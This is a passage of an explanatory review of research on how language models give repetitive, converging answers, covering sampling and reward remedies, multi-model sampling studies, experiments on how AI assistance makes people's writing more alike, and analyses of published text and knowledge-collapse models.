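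People who run a model themselves can also change the sampling. In *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues have the model invent a persona and answer in its voice. They also remove unlikely tokens at a temperature of 1, then raise the temperature to 4 or more for those that remain. If only "river" (80%) and "thief" (15%) survive the cut-off, a temperature of 4 makes the split about 60 to 40. In five open-weight models, combining personas with this sampling method reduced the average similarity of answers from about 0.85 to 0.65. A language model rated the answers' coherence between 7 and 7.5 out of 10, but that score does not show whether users wanted an answer from an invented character.

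Other remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give every answer above a quality threshold the same basic reward, plus a bonus for being rare under the reference model. With β at 0.1, a bonus of about 0.28 would make "weaver", at 5%, as likely as "river", at 80%. On creative requests to a small Qwen model, their best version produced 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.88 for one standard method. Quality was about the same on the training reward and higher on a separate reward model, but embedding diversity did not improve. In principle, the threshold also removes an excellent answer's advantage over one that is merely good enough.

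*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each answer by that answer's current probability, which has a similar effect. *PRISM* (2026) lists several methods that reward differences in meaning or wording directly. One of the best known is DARLING, which Tianjian Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train for quality and diversity together.

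Such rewards need careful balancing. Suppose a model writes ten answers, eight with a river metaphor, one with a thief and one with a weaver, all with a quality of 8. The developer multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that use a different metaphor. Each river answer then gets a reward of about 1.8, while the thief answer gets 8. But if a clumsy new metaphor with a quality of 3 replaced the weaver, it would get a reward of 3, so training would favour it over a good river metaphor.

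## What sampling of released models shows

Researchers can trace how a model's outputs narrow during post-training only when its developer publishes the intermediate versions. The companies behind the most popular assistants keep theirs private, so researchers test those models by collecting many answers to the same prompts.

### The *Artificial Hivemind* experiment

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. They chose 100 English requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had people confirm that the requests were open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times.

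For each set of 50 answers, the team averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets and 0.9 in 44%. Pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were almost as close, with a mean similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which had a mean similarity of 0.81, shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" in their descriptions of a range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

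The team also measured how much different models' answers overlapped. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 answers, picked the 50 most similar to one another and counted the models that had written them. Those 50 answers came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers.

Changing the sampling method did not remove the repetition. Min-p sampling excludes more unlikely tokens when a model is confident and fewer when it is unsure, which allows higher temperatures. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of responses from the same model still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

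The paper's appendix qualifies its title with three caveats: some convergence between models is statistically expected, embedding similarity may miss some creative variation, and describing the time metaphors as rivers and weavers may oversimplify them.

### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to different requests are too easy a comparison. One request asks for a blurb introducing an invented religion, and another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers about the religion share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they would score far above 0.2 even if two people with quite different ideas had written them.

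A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer's team looked for such pairs in answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared with them. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the pairs had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 requests, they had a language model label the main idea of each answer, and the median was 0.70. The table compares these pairs with the min-p result.

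| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| Any two answers from one model, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Only about one pair in 2,000 scores that high when the answers are to different requests, but between a fifth and a third of pairs do when the answers give different ideas for the same request. Pairs from one model still pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. The different-idea pairs also come from language models, so any style that all the models share raises their scores too, by an amount that could be measured only with answers from people.

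If all 25 models wrote interchangeable answers, a random 50 of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 models. The actual count was eight, which is closer to one than to 22, so the models remain partly distinguishable. Nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 writers who think differently.

Schaeffer's team also found that time is an unusually favourable example, because it produced less variety within models than any of the other 11 metaphor topics they tested. The plot that seemed to show two clusters was a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings. In the team's own data, such projections captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

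Even so, the newer models still gave repetitive answers. The river appeared in about 80% of the metaphors for time that the team collected from them, and the similarity within those models was close to the original result. The re-examination leaves open whether people would give more varied answers.

### Comparisons with people

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared 22 language models with 102 people from an online survey platform on three standard creativity tests, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. One test is to list creative uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. Another is to write a chain of up to 20 words that follow from a starting word, such as "snow". The third is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

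Individual models did about as well as the average person, or slightly better, on most of the tests. But on all three tests, the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's, especially when the models came from the same company.

This comparison with people is better evidence of convergence than a high similarity score alone. People and models answered the same prompts, so any similarity caused by sharing a prompt affects both groups. Two of the tests also require only single words, so a shared writing style could do little to raise the score. However, the study used only short verbal tasks and commercial assistants.

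*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Wenger co-authored, cites other researchers' finding that "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists on the test of unrelated nouns. It also cites a larger study, with 9,198 people, in which people were slightly more creative on average than models on that test.

Parikh's one-word census of 105 models counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Most models answered eight times in each of 96 categories, to prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Oak was 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

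For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students, who had listed as many examples as possible in published surveys. The comparison uses each student's first answer.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Share of "oak" among trees | 95% | 31% |
| Share of "orange" among fruits | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories, one vote per model | 2.2 | 8.9 |

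The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. The students were a narrow group, surveyed around 2004, so a broader population would probably have varied more. The comparison is also inexact because listing many examples is a different task from giving a single one.

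The most common word in the language was the models' favourite answer in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models are not just picking the most common word. The 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than the full group, so small, weak models did not produce the concentration either.

The one-word reply rule matters only in some categories. When Parikh dropped it, oak was still the most common answer for trees, at 95%. For painters, the most common answer changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, whose full name is more than one word.

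### Different from the others, or varied

The census also gives each model a score for how unusual its answers are:

surprisal = average of −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer that makes up 95% of the other models' answers scores 0.07 bits, and one that makes up 1% scores 6.6 bits. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4.

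A model can score high because its usual answers differ from other models' or because its answers vary more between attempts. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts. Those answers differ from the other models', but asking again produces no variety. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 mostly because it sampled more widely. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model, so its most likely answers are conventional.

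Setting the temperature to 0 made no difference for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Their scores therefore reflect the developer's sampling settings as well as the training.

Reasoning before answering also seems to make models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more typical answers with their default settings than without reasoning. The average score was 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off reasoning in an Olmo model, they found that diversity did not recover, but they measured the variety of that one model's longer answers rather than its distance from other models.

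Models that avoid the favourite often agree on the second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution.

### Languages other than English

Jiang and colleagues used only English prompts but expected similar results in other languages. Davey and colleagues tested this on 23 open-weight models with 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages. The prompts came from a collection that also includes answers written by volunteers.

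In all 13 languages, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people. Different models also resembled one another more than different people did, except in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 had a higher average similarity than the people did. The other eight all included one of two tiny models that often wrote incoherent text outside English.

The difference between one model and several people ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. Only Basque's place at the bottom of this ranking is reliable, because the other languages changed places when the team compared character sequences instead of embeddings. Volunteers had also written separate prompts for each language, so the topics differed.

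The best predictor of the difference was how well a model handled the language, which Davey's team measured by having the models translate 1,012 English sentences into each language and scoring the translations. A model that scored one standard deviation higher had a difference about 0.04 larger. This relationship held with three embedding models and when the team excluded cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language. Neither the amount of Wikipedia text in a language nor the complexity of its word forms reliably predicted the difference.

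If the relationship is causal, assistants could become more repetitive in smaller languages as they get better at them. The study can't establish causation, because the team only observed existing models. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and Basque is the only one with little training data.

### What a better prompt changes

Jiang and colleagues called for changes in training because min-p sampling had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and that min-p may never have worked. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer and two co-authors reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found that min-p had no advantage in diversity over standard sampling.

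The team then tested a simpler remedy, writing five new versions of the metaphor prompt in advance and running them on 12 topics and 15 models. In separate versions, they asked the model for a creative metaphor, for an original metaphor without clichés, for inspiration from an unexpected field, and to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In the last version, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. On three embedding measures, each version beat the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons.

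Longer answers do not explain the gains, since the poet version had the largest gain and the shortest answers. It is less clear whether the new prompts produced more ideas. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, leaving out those it could not classify. The most common idea made up 48% of the classified answers to the plain prompt and 34% to 35% with the strongest versions, but the effective number of ideas did not clearly rise.

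The labelling also became less reliable. The language model failed to classify 20% of the answers to the plain prompt and 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest versions. The unclassified answers might contain new ideas that the labels missed, or they might be muddled. Schaeffer's team did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

Other tests suggest that when models are asked for originality, they often converge on a new common answer. Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, and they named four different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Dolan reports that in Wenger and Kenett's study, telling the models to give bold, unconventional answers made individual answers slightly more original, but different models' answers were still similar. Raising the temperature added variety, but the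 models soon produced gibberish.

A prompt can make a dominant answer less common without giving a large group of users many different answers. Prompting still has a practical advantage, because a company can add the instruction to its product without retraining the model or relying on users to write better prompts.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Two studies of successive releases seem to disagree. Patel and colleagues found that models' creative answers have become more alike since 2023. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models generally give a wider range of factual claims.

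| | Patel and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 from 12 developers, released up to July 2026 | 27 from four families, released up to August 2025 |
| Task | Unusual uses for ten objects, and 100 open-ended requests | Information about 155 topics |
| Answers | One per model for each prompt | 200 per model for each topic, from differently worded prompts |
| Comparison | Between models from different developers | Within each model |
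| Measure | Embedding distance | Effective number of distinct claims |
| Outside baseline | None | Google search results |
| Trend | Less variety | More variety in three of the four families |

Patel's team sorted the models into nine release periods and compared only models from the same period. For the unusual uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the open-ended requests, the same 100 that Jiang's team had used, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

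To check that no single model was responsible for the decline, the analysis was repeated 1,000 times, each with a new random choice of one model per family in each period. The trend was downward every time. This check varies the models but not the prompts, and the larger fall is based on only ten objects. The early periods also contain few models.

Wright's team asked each model about topics such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War in 200 ways, based on real users' requests. Another language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that implied each other. They then calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

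The range of claims grew most clearly in Google's Gemma 3 models and in GPT-5, whose range was more than five times as wide as GPT-4o's. Qwen models barely changed, and the largest Llama models became less varied. Smaller models generally gave more varied claims than larger ones. However, the study did not measure accuracy, so a model that invents things can score higher for variety than one that sticks to well-known facts.

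Search results were more varied than any model's output. Forty Google pages on a topic contained an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, had 2,621, about 16% fewer. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 18.7% is how much higher the search figure is than GPT-5's.

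The result also depends on the number of pages. With 20 pages, search had an effective number of about 2,330, which is below GPT-5's. Both search figures are probably too low, because the researchers had too few pages to capture the full range of claims on the web. But few people read even 20 pages about a topic.

Giving the models passages from the search results raised the effective number by about 656, from an average of 940. The gain was larger for American topics than for those of many other countries, probably because the team ran its searches from the United States. Without the search results, the models' answers on topics from five of eight countries reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition. The reverse was not true for any country. This bias is unsurprising because the models were answering in English, but it could still hide local knowledge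 from users.

### How both trends could be true

Variety within models can grow while the differences between them shrink. Suppose that in 2023 one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, and that by 2026 both draw evenly on the same six metaphors. Each model now uses six metaphors instead of one, as in Wright's result. But the two models' answers, which never matched in 2023, now match one time in six, as in Patel's result.

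Patel's data cannot confirm this explanation because they include only a single answer per prompt. Such data cannot show whether the distance between models fell because their typical answers moved closer together or because each model became more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues measured both repetition within models and similarity between them. In open-weight models, they found roughly the opposite pattern, with more repetition and less similarity.

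The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues scored their own answers with embeddings, as Jiang's team had done, the general upward trend disappeared, along with the differences between small and large models and the benefit of adding search results. Only GPT-5 and the first Gemma model stood out. Embeddings combine topic, wording and meaning, so two essays about the Berlin Wall can score as similar even if they contain different facts. In Wright's example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to one that denies it.

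Embeddings could also exaggerate the convergence in creative answers. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses for an object as one text. If assistants have adopted similar layouts and explanations, the embeddings could become more similar even if the uses have not changed. Counting the distinct uses would test this.

The tasks test different abilities. A model that knows more can add new facts about the Falklands War, but that knowledge won't necessarily lead it to choose a less obvious use for a shoe. Longer answers may also increase variety because they have room for less common facts. This could also explain why different models seem more distinct on factual questions. Wright's team found that the models' claims differed considerably and suggested asking several models, whereas Parikh found that switching models added little variety to one-word answers.

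Timing might explain some of the conflict. The decline that Patel's team found on open-ended requests was clearest from 2025 onwards, while Wright's newest model dates from August 2025. A study of factual claims in models released since then might find a different trend.

The mix of models in each period is another possible cause. Parikh found that answers from six major developers became more conventional with newer releases, but the trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant once small, cheap models were separated from flagships. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still moved towards the common answers, while several of the newest Claude models moved away from them. Patel's team balanced the model families in each period but not model sizes. Repeating their test with several answers per prompt and models of similar size would show whether assistants are converging or the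 selection of models has changed.

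## What experiments with people show

Researchers test whether AI makes its users' work more alike by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, then comparing how similar the results are within each group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already write differently from people who don't.

### The average effect

To estimate the average effect, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. The work that people produced with AI was more alike. The conference paper on this review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, where

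d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation of the similarity scores

This is a small effect. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 63% of the scores with AI are above the average score without it, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found that ideas were less diverse among people who worked with AI, and that what they produced was slightly more creative.

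The size of the effect depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in tasks such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, and there was no strong evidence that it differed between those tasks, writing and visual art. A defined problem has fewer plausible answers, so people may rely more on the assistant's first suggestions.

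The average also combines studies that disagree, including one large experiment in which AI ideas made people's ideas more varied. Some of the 19 studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, rather than running laboratory experiments.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers could not change the prompt or paste the ideas into their stories. Of those with access, 88% requested at least one idea.

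Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the people who wrote alone. "Usefulness" means how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The similarity scores run from 0 to 100.

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the story | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness of the story | +3.7% | +9.0% |
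| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +4.29 points | +4.11 points |

The increase of 0.87 points is about 11% of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which spanned 8.1 points from lowest to highest. The last row suggests that the increase occurred because writers stayed close to the idea they had seen.

The gains in quality went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. With up to five ideas from AI, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI, but the range of stories narrows as more writers use it.

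Every request for an idea on a given topic used the same prompt, which may have caused part of the convergence. To test this, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas. Stories people wrote from these plots were about as varied as stories by people working alone, with some evidence that they were more varied when each writer saw a single plot.

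### Where the repetition enters a text

Doshi and Hauser's writers had to put the AI's ideas into their own words, but Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied people who could insert AI text directly. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time.

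| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Average similarity of the essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word sequences that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Padmakumar and He tried four cut-offs for treating two main points as the same, and essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share of distinct points at each one. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. These results fit the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, but the experiment compared only one model of each kind, so other differences between the two could explain the results.

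The keystroke records show that the repetition came from InstructGPT, which contributed the same phrases to different essays. "Keep up with the news" appeared six times in the essays people wrote alone and 14 times in those written with InstructGPT. InstructGPT's five suggestions were also more similar to one another than GPT-3's, with average similarity scores of 0.20 and 0.11. Using InstructGPT did not make the sentences people typed themselves less varied.

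AI suggestions can make people's writing more alike by supplying either the words or the idea. On the evidence above, AI makes essays more alike only to the extent that people insert its text. Doshi and Hauser's writers could not insert any AI text, but their stories still became more alike.

### Indian and American writers

If everyone's writing moves towards the same model's defaults, the writing that differs most from those defaults would change the most. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

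The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing was moving towards the other's, the researchers compared texts one group wrote with AI to texts the other wrote without it. Indian texts written with AI were closer to unaided American texts than unaided Indian texts were, with an effect size of 0.22. American texts written with AI also moved towards unaided Indian ones, but the effect was smaller, at 0.12.

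The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided texts to 83.5% on texts written with AI. For the leave requests alone, which didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so on these requests the classifier had lost most of its ability to tell the two groups apart.

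Changes in content were harder to establish. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, while sushi was the choice in three essays written with AI. But the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from three in 24 without AI to five in 36 with it. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, while those without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps.

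The Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied with AI, matching the Americans'. A score for variety within each text would therefore have improved while the two groups' writing became more alike.

The paper's statistical tests overstate how certain these similarity results are. Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, but only 118 people wrote the texts, and one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. The direction of the shift is plausible given GPT-4o's first suggestions, but the evidence for it is a small difference between two small effects.

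### When people can rework the drafts

Most of these experiments only let people accept or ignore a suggestion. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan let people chat freely with GPT5-Mini. In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half the people in each trial had access to the AI. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

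Among people with AI, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. On embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were. Editing and further prompting therefore restored much of the variety, but the final texts were still significantly more alike with AI than without it in 19 of 28 tests. Jo and Raghavan's method accounts for the overlap between pairs, which avoids the statistical problem in the study of Indian and American writers.

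The story writers' edits changed wording more than substance. By the end of the trial, measures based on shared words no longer showed a clear difference between writers with and without AI, but embedding measures still did.

In the pitch trial, on six of seven embedding measures, people with AI who were offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those offered one for quality. They kept less of the AI's text, though they did not use the AI much less. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% when the bonus was for quality. The smaller story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Even with the originality bonus, people with AI wrote less varied texts than people without AI, and the technical quality of their texts was somewhat lower.

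People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text. This comparison was not randomised, so it does not show that experience causes reliance, but it also does not suggest that people will naturally learn to use AI in more varied ways.

### An experiment in which AI added variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite effect in one of the largest experiments on the subject. The researchers recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals, and collected 3,414 ideas for creative uses of a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers.

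Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the control group, the six examples came from the people who had answered most recently, so each idea could influence the next few participants. This chain restarted after 20 answers. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT-3.5 replaced a few or many of the human examples, with or without a label saying they came from AI.

People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than the control group did, whether or not the AI ideas were labelled. The effect was much smaller among people who saw only a few AI ideas, and it was significant only when those ideas were unlabelled. Participants' ideas were no more creative on average, according to an automatic scorer that tracks human ratings well.

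In the control group, ideas became more alike as each chain went on, because people were copying one another. When people saw many AI examples, this convergence disappeared. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly counteracted it by bringing in material from outside the group.

This result conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who saw no examples, while Ashkinaze's team compared them with people who were already influencing one another. Participants in the Ashkinaze study also saw AI ideas but had no assistant to write for them. The study had no group that saw fresh human ideas from outside the chain, so any outside source might have worked as well as ChatGPT. The result still matters because people in offices and on social media copy one another, and comparing AI users with people working in isolation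 may overstate how much variety AI takes away.

### After people stop using AI

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI's effect ends when people stop using it, as it should if AI changes only the text they insert. For a week, 61 students listed uses for a common object and solved a product-design problem each day. About half of them had help from ChatGPT on days two to six. None of the students had it on days one and seven, or in a follow-up on day 30.

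The students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but by day seven their advantage had mostly disappeared. Their answers stayed more alike than the other group's. On day one, the average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. On day 30, when the task was to list uses for a sponge, the averages were 0.39 and 0.33, respectively.

The result is striking, but the study was small. The day-30 comparison used only one object, and similarity varied considerably between tasks even among students who never used ChatGPT. The paper is also inconsistent about creativity on day 30. Its text reports no significant differences, but one of its tables shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users.

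Other evidence on after-effects is mixed. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence in the few studies that tested for it, but they consider that conclusion tentative. In a design experiment, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that brief use of generative AI did not broadly change participants' creative thinking. That result concerns individual thinking, not how similar different people's ideas were.

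### How everyday use differs

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour and involved a few hundred words at most. A novelist or a product team works for months, which could weaken the homogenising effect by giving them time to abandon a first idea, or strengthen it by giving them more occasions to accept an AI suggestion. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

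Each experiment also gave everyone in an AI group the same model. People who use different assistants might converge less, though perhaps not by much, because different models often gave the same answers in Parikh's one-word census. Apart from GPT5-Mini, all the models described here date from 2024 or earlier, and studies of newer models conflict on whether their answers have become more or less varied.

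Newer systems can also do far more of the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research, people have stayed in charge of the writing and AI has only supplied suggestions. If people instead delegate a whole text and read it once, the first drafts in Jo and Raghavan's trials are the better guide, and these were much more alike than the edited versions.

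Finally, the experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does, while real populations are mixed. Jo and Raghavan found that AI drafts formed a cluster separate from the human stories, so moderate AI use could widen the overall range. Suppose the average distance is 0.50 between two unaided texts, 0.40 between two AI-assisted texts and 0.56 between one of each. If half the population uses AI, the average distance between two random texts is 0.505, slightly more than with no AI. If three-quarters use it, the average falls to 0.47, and if everyone does, to 0.40. Variety could therefore hold steady as AI use begins to spread and fall only later.

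## What studies of published text show

To see whether writing is becoming more alike outside the laboratory, researchers compare published text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes how easily obtained AI answers could narrow what a society knows, even if every answer is true. Its model represents all knowledge as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

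In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn something or do nothing. Those who learn can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, which represents work such as searching an archive. Or they can pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, a little over half of the curve. The 100 most recent samples form the public's picture of the truth.

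People earn more from samples that bring the public picture closer to the truth. If everyone neglects the tails, samples from the tails become more valuable, so people who notice have a reason to pay for them. But people judge each source only by its recent results. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives, takes the public picture for the whole truth and searches only within that narrower range.

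The key parameter is how much cheaper AI is. The table shows the distance between the public picture and the truth after nine generations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| AI discount | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40 |

Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. The paper gives a figure of 3.2 times for the 50% discount, but the distances it reports imply about 4.4 times.

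The effect nearly disappears if AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean. It also shrinks if people learn quickly which source is more valuable. Without new generations, the public picture loses its tails but does not keep narrowing, so the collapse is progressive only if people mistake what is widely known for all there is to know. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and the distances illustrate a mechanism but do not predict the size of a real effect.

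Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which people who work on a problem learn about their own situation and also add a little to shared knowledge. Tailored advice from AI agents makes this effort less worthwhile. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's useful general knowledge could gradually disappear as a result. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when AI is available, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

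Both models are about knowledge, but most studies of published text measure style, which is easier to score.

### Style in stories, news and abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. About 778,000 of the texts belong to three collections that span ChatGPT's release: stories from Reddit, local news from the website Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers from the repository arXiv. They used the rest, which include student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress, in a separate experiment.

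The team scored each text on five features of its complexity, such as the range of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated how much these scores varied from text to text. They then fitted this model:

variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after it) + b₃ × time since the release

Here b₁ is the existing trend, b₂ is a sudden change at the release, and b₃ is any later change in the trend. Without b₁, a decline that began in 2018 could look like an effect of ChatGPT.

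They also ran a Granger test, which checks whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helps to predict the variance better than the variance's past values alone. Even if it does, something else could be driving both the share and the variance.

| | Reddit stories | Patch news | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 318,490 | 379,583 | 80,238 |
| End of the data | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024 |
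| Variance before the release | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Falling |
| Sudden change at the release | None clear | Drop | None clear |
| Variance after the release | Falling | Falling | Falling almost three times as fast |
| AI use helps to predict the variance | Yes | No | Yes |

The press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), reports a sharp drop when ChatGPT came out, but only one of the three collections, Patch, had a significant one. That drop is hard to attribute to AI, since few of Patch's contributors could have adopted ChatGPT immediately. The later decline, which appears in all three, fits gradual adoption better.

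The Granger tests use little data. For Reddit, the test uses the previous 20 months to predict each month, but only 24 months of data follow the release. The Patch data end 12 months after it, so the failure to find a link there is weak evidence that none exists. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards protected news writing, although they chose Patch partly because its contributors have more freedom than reporters at larger outlets.

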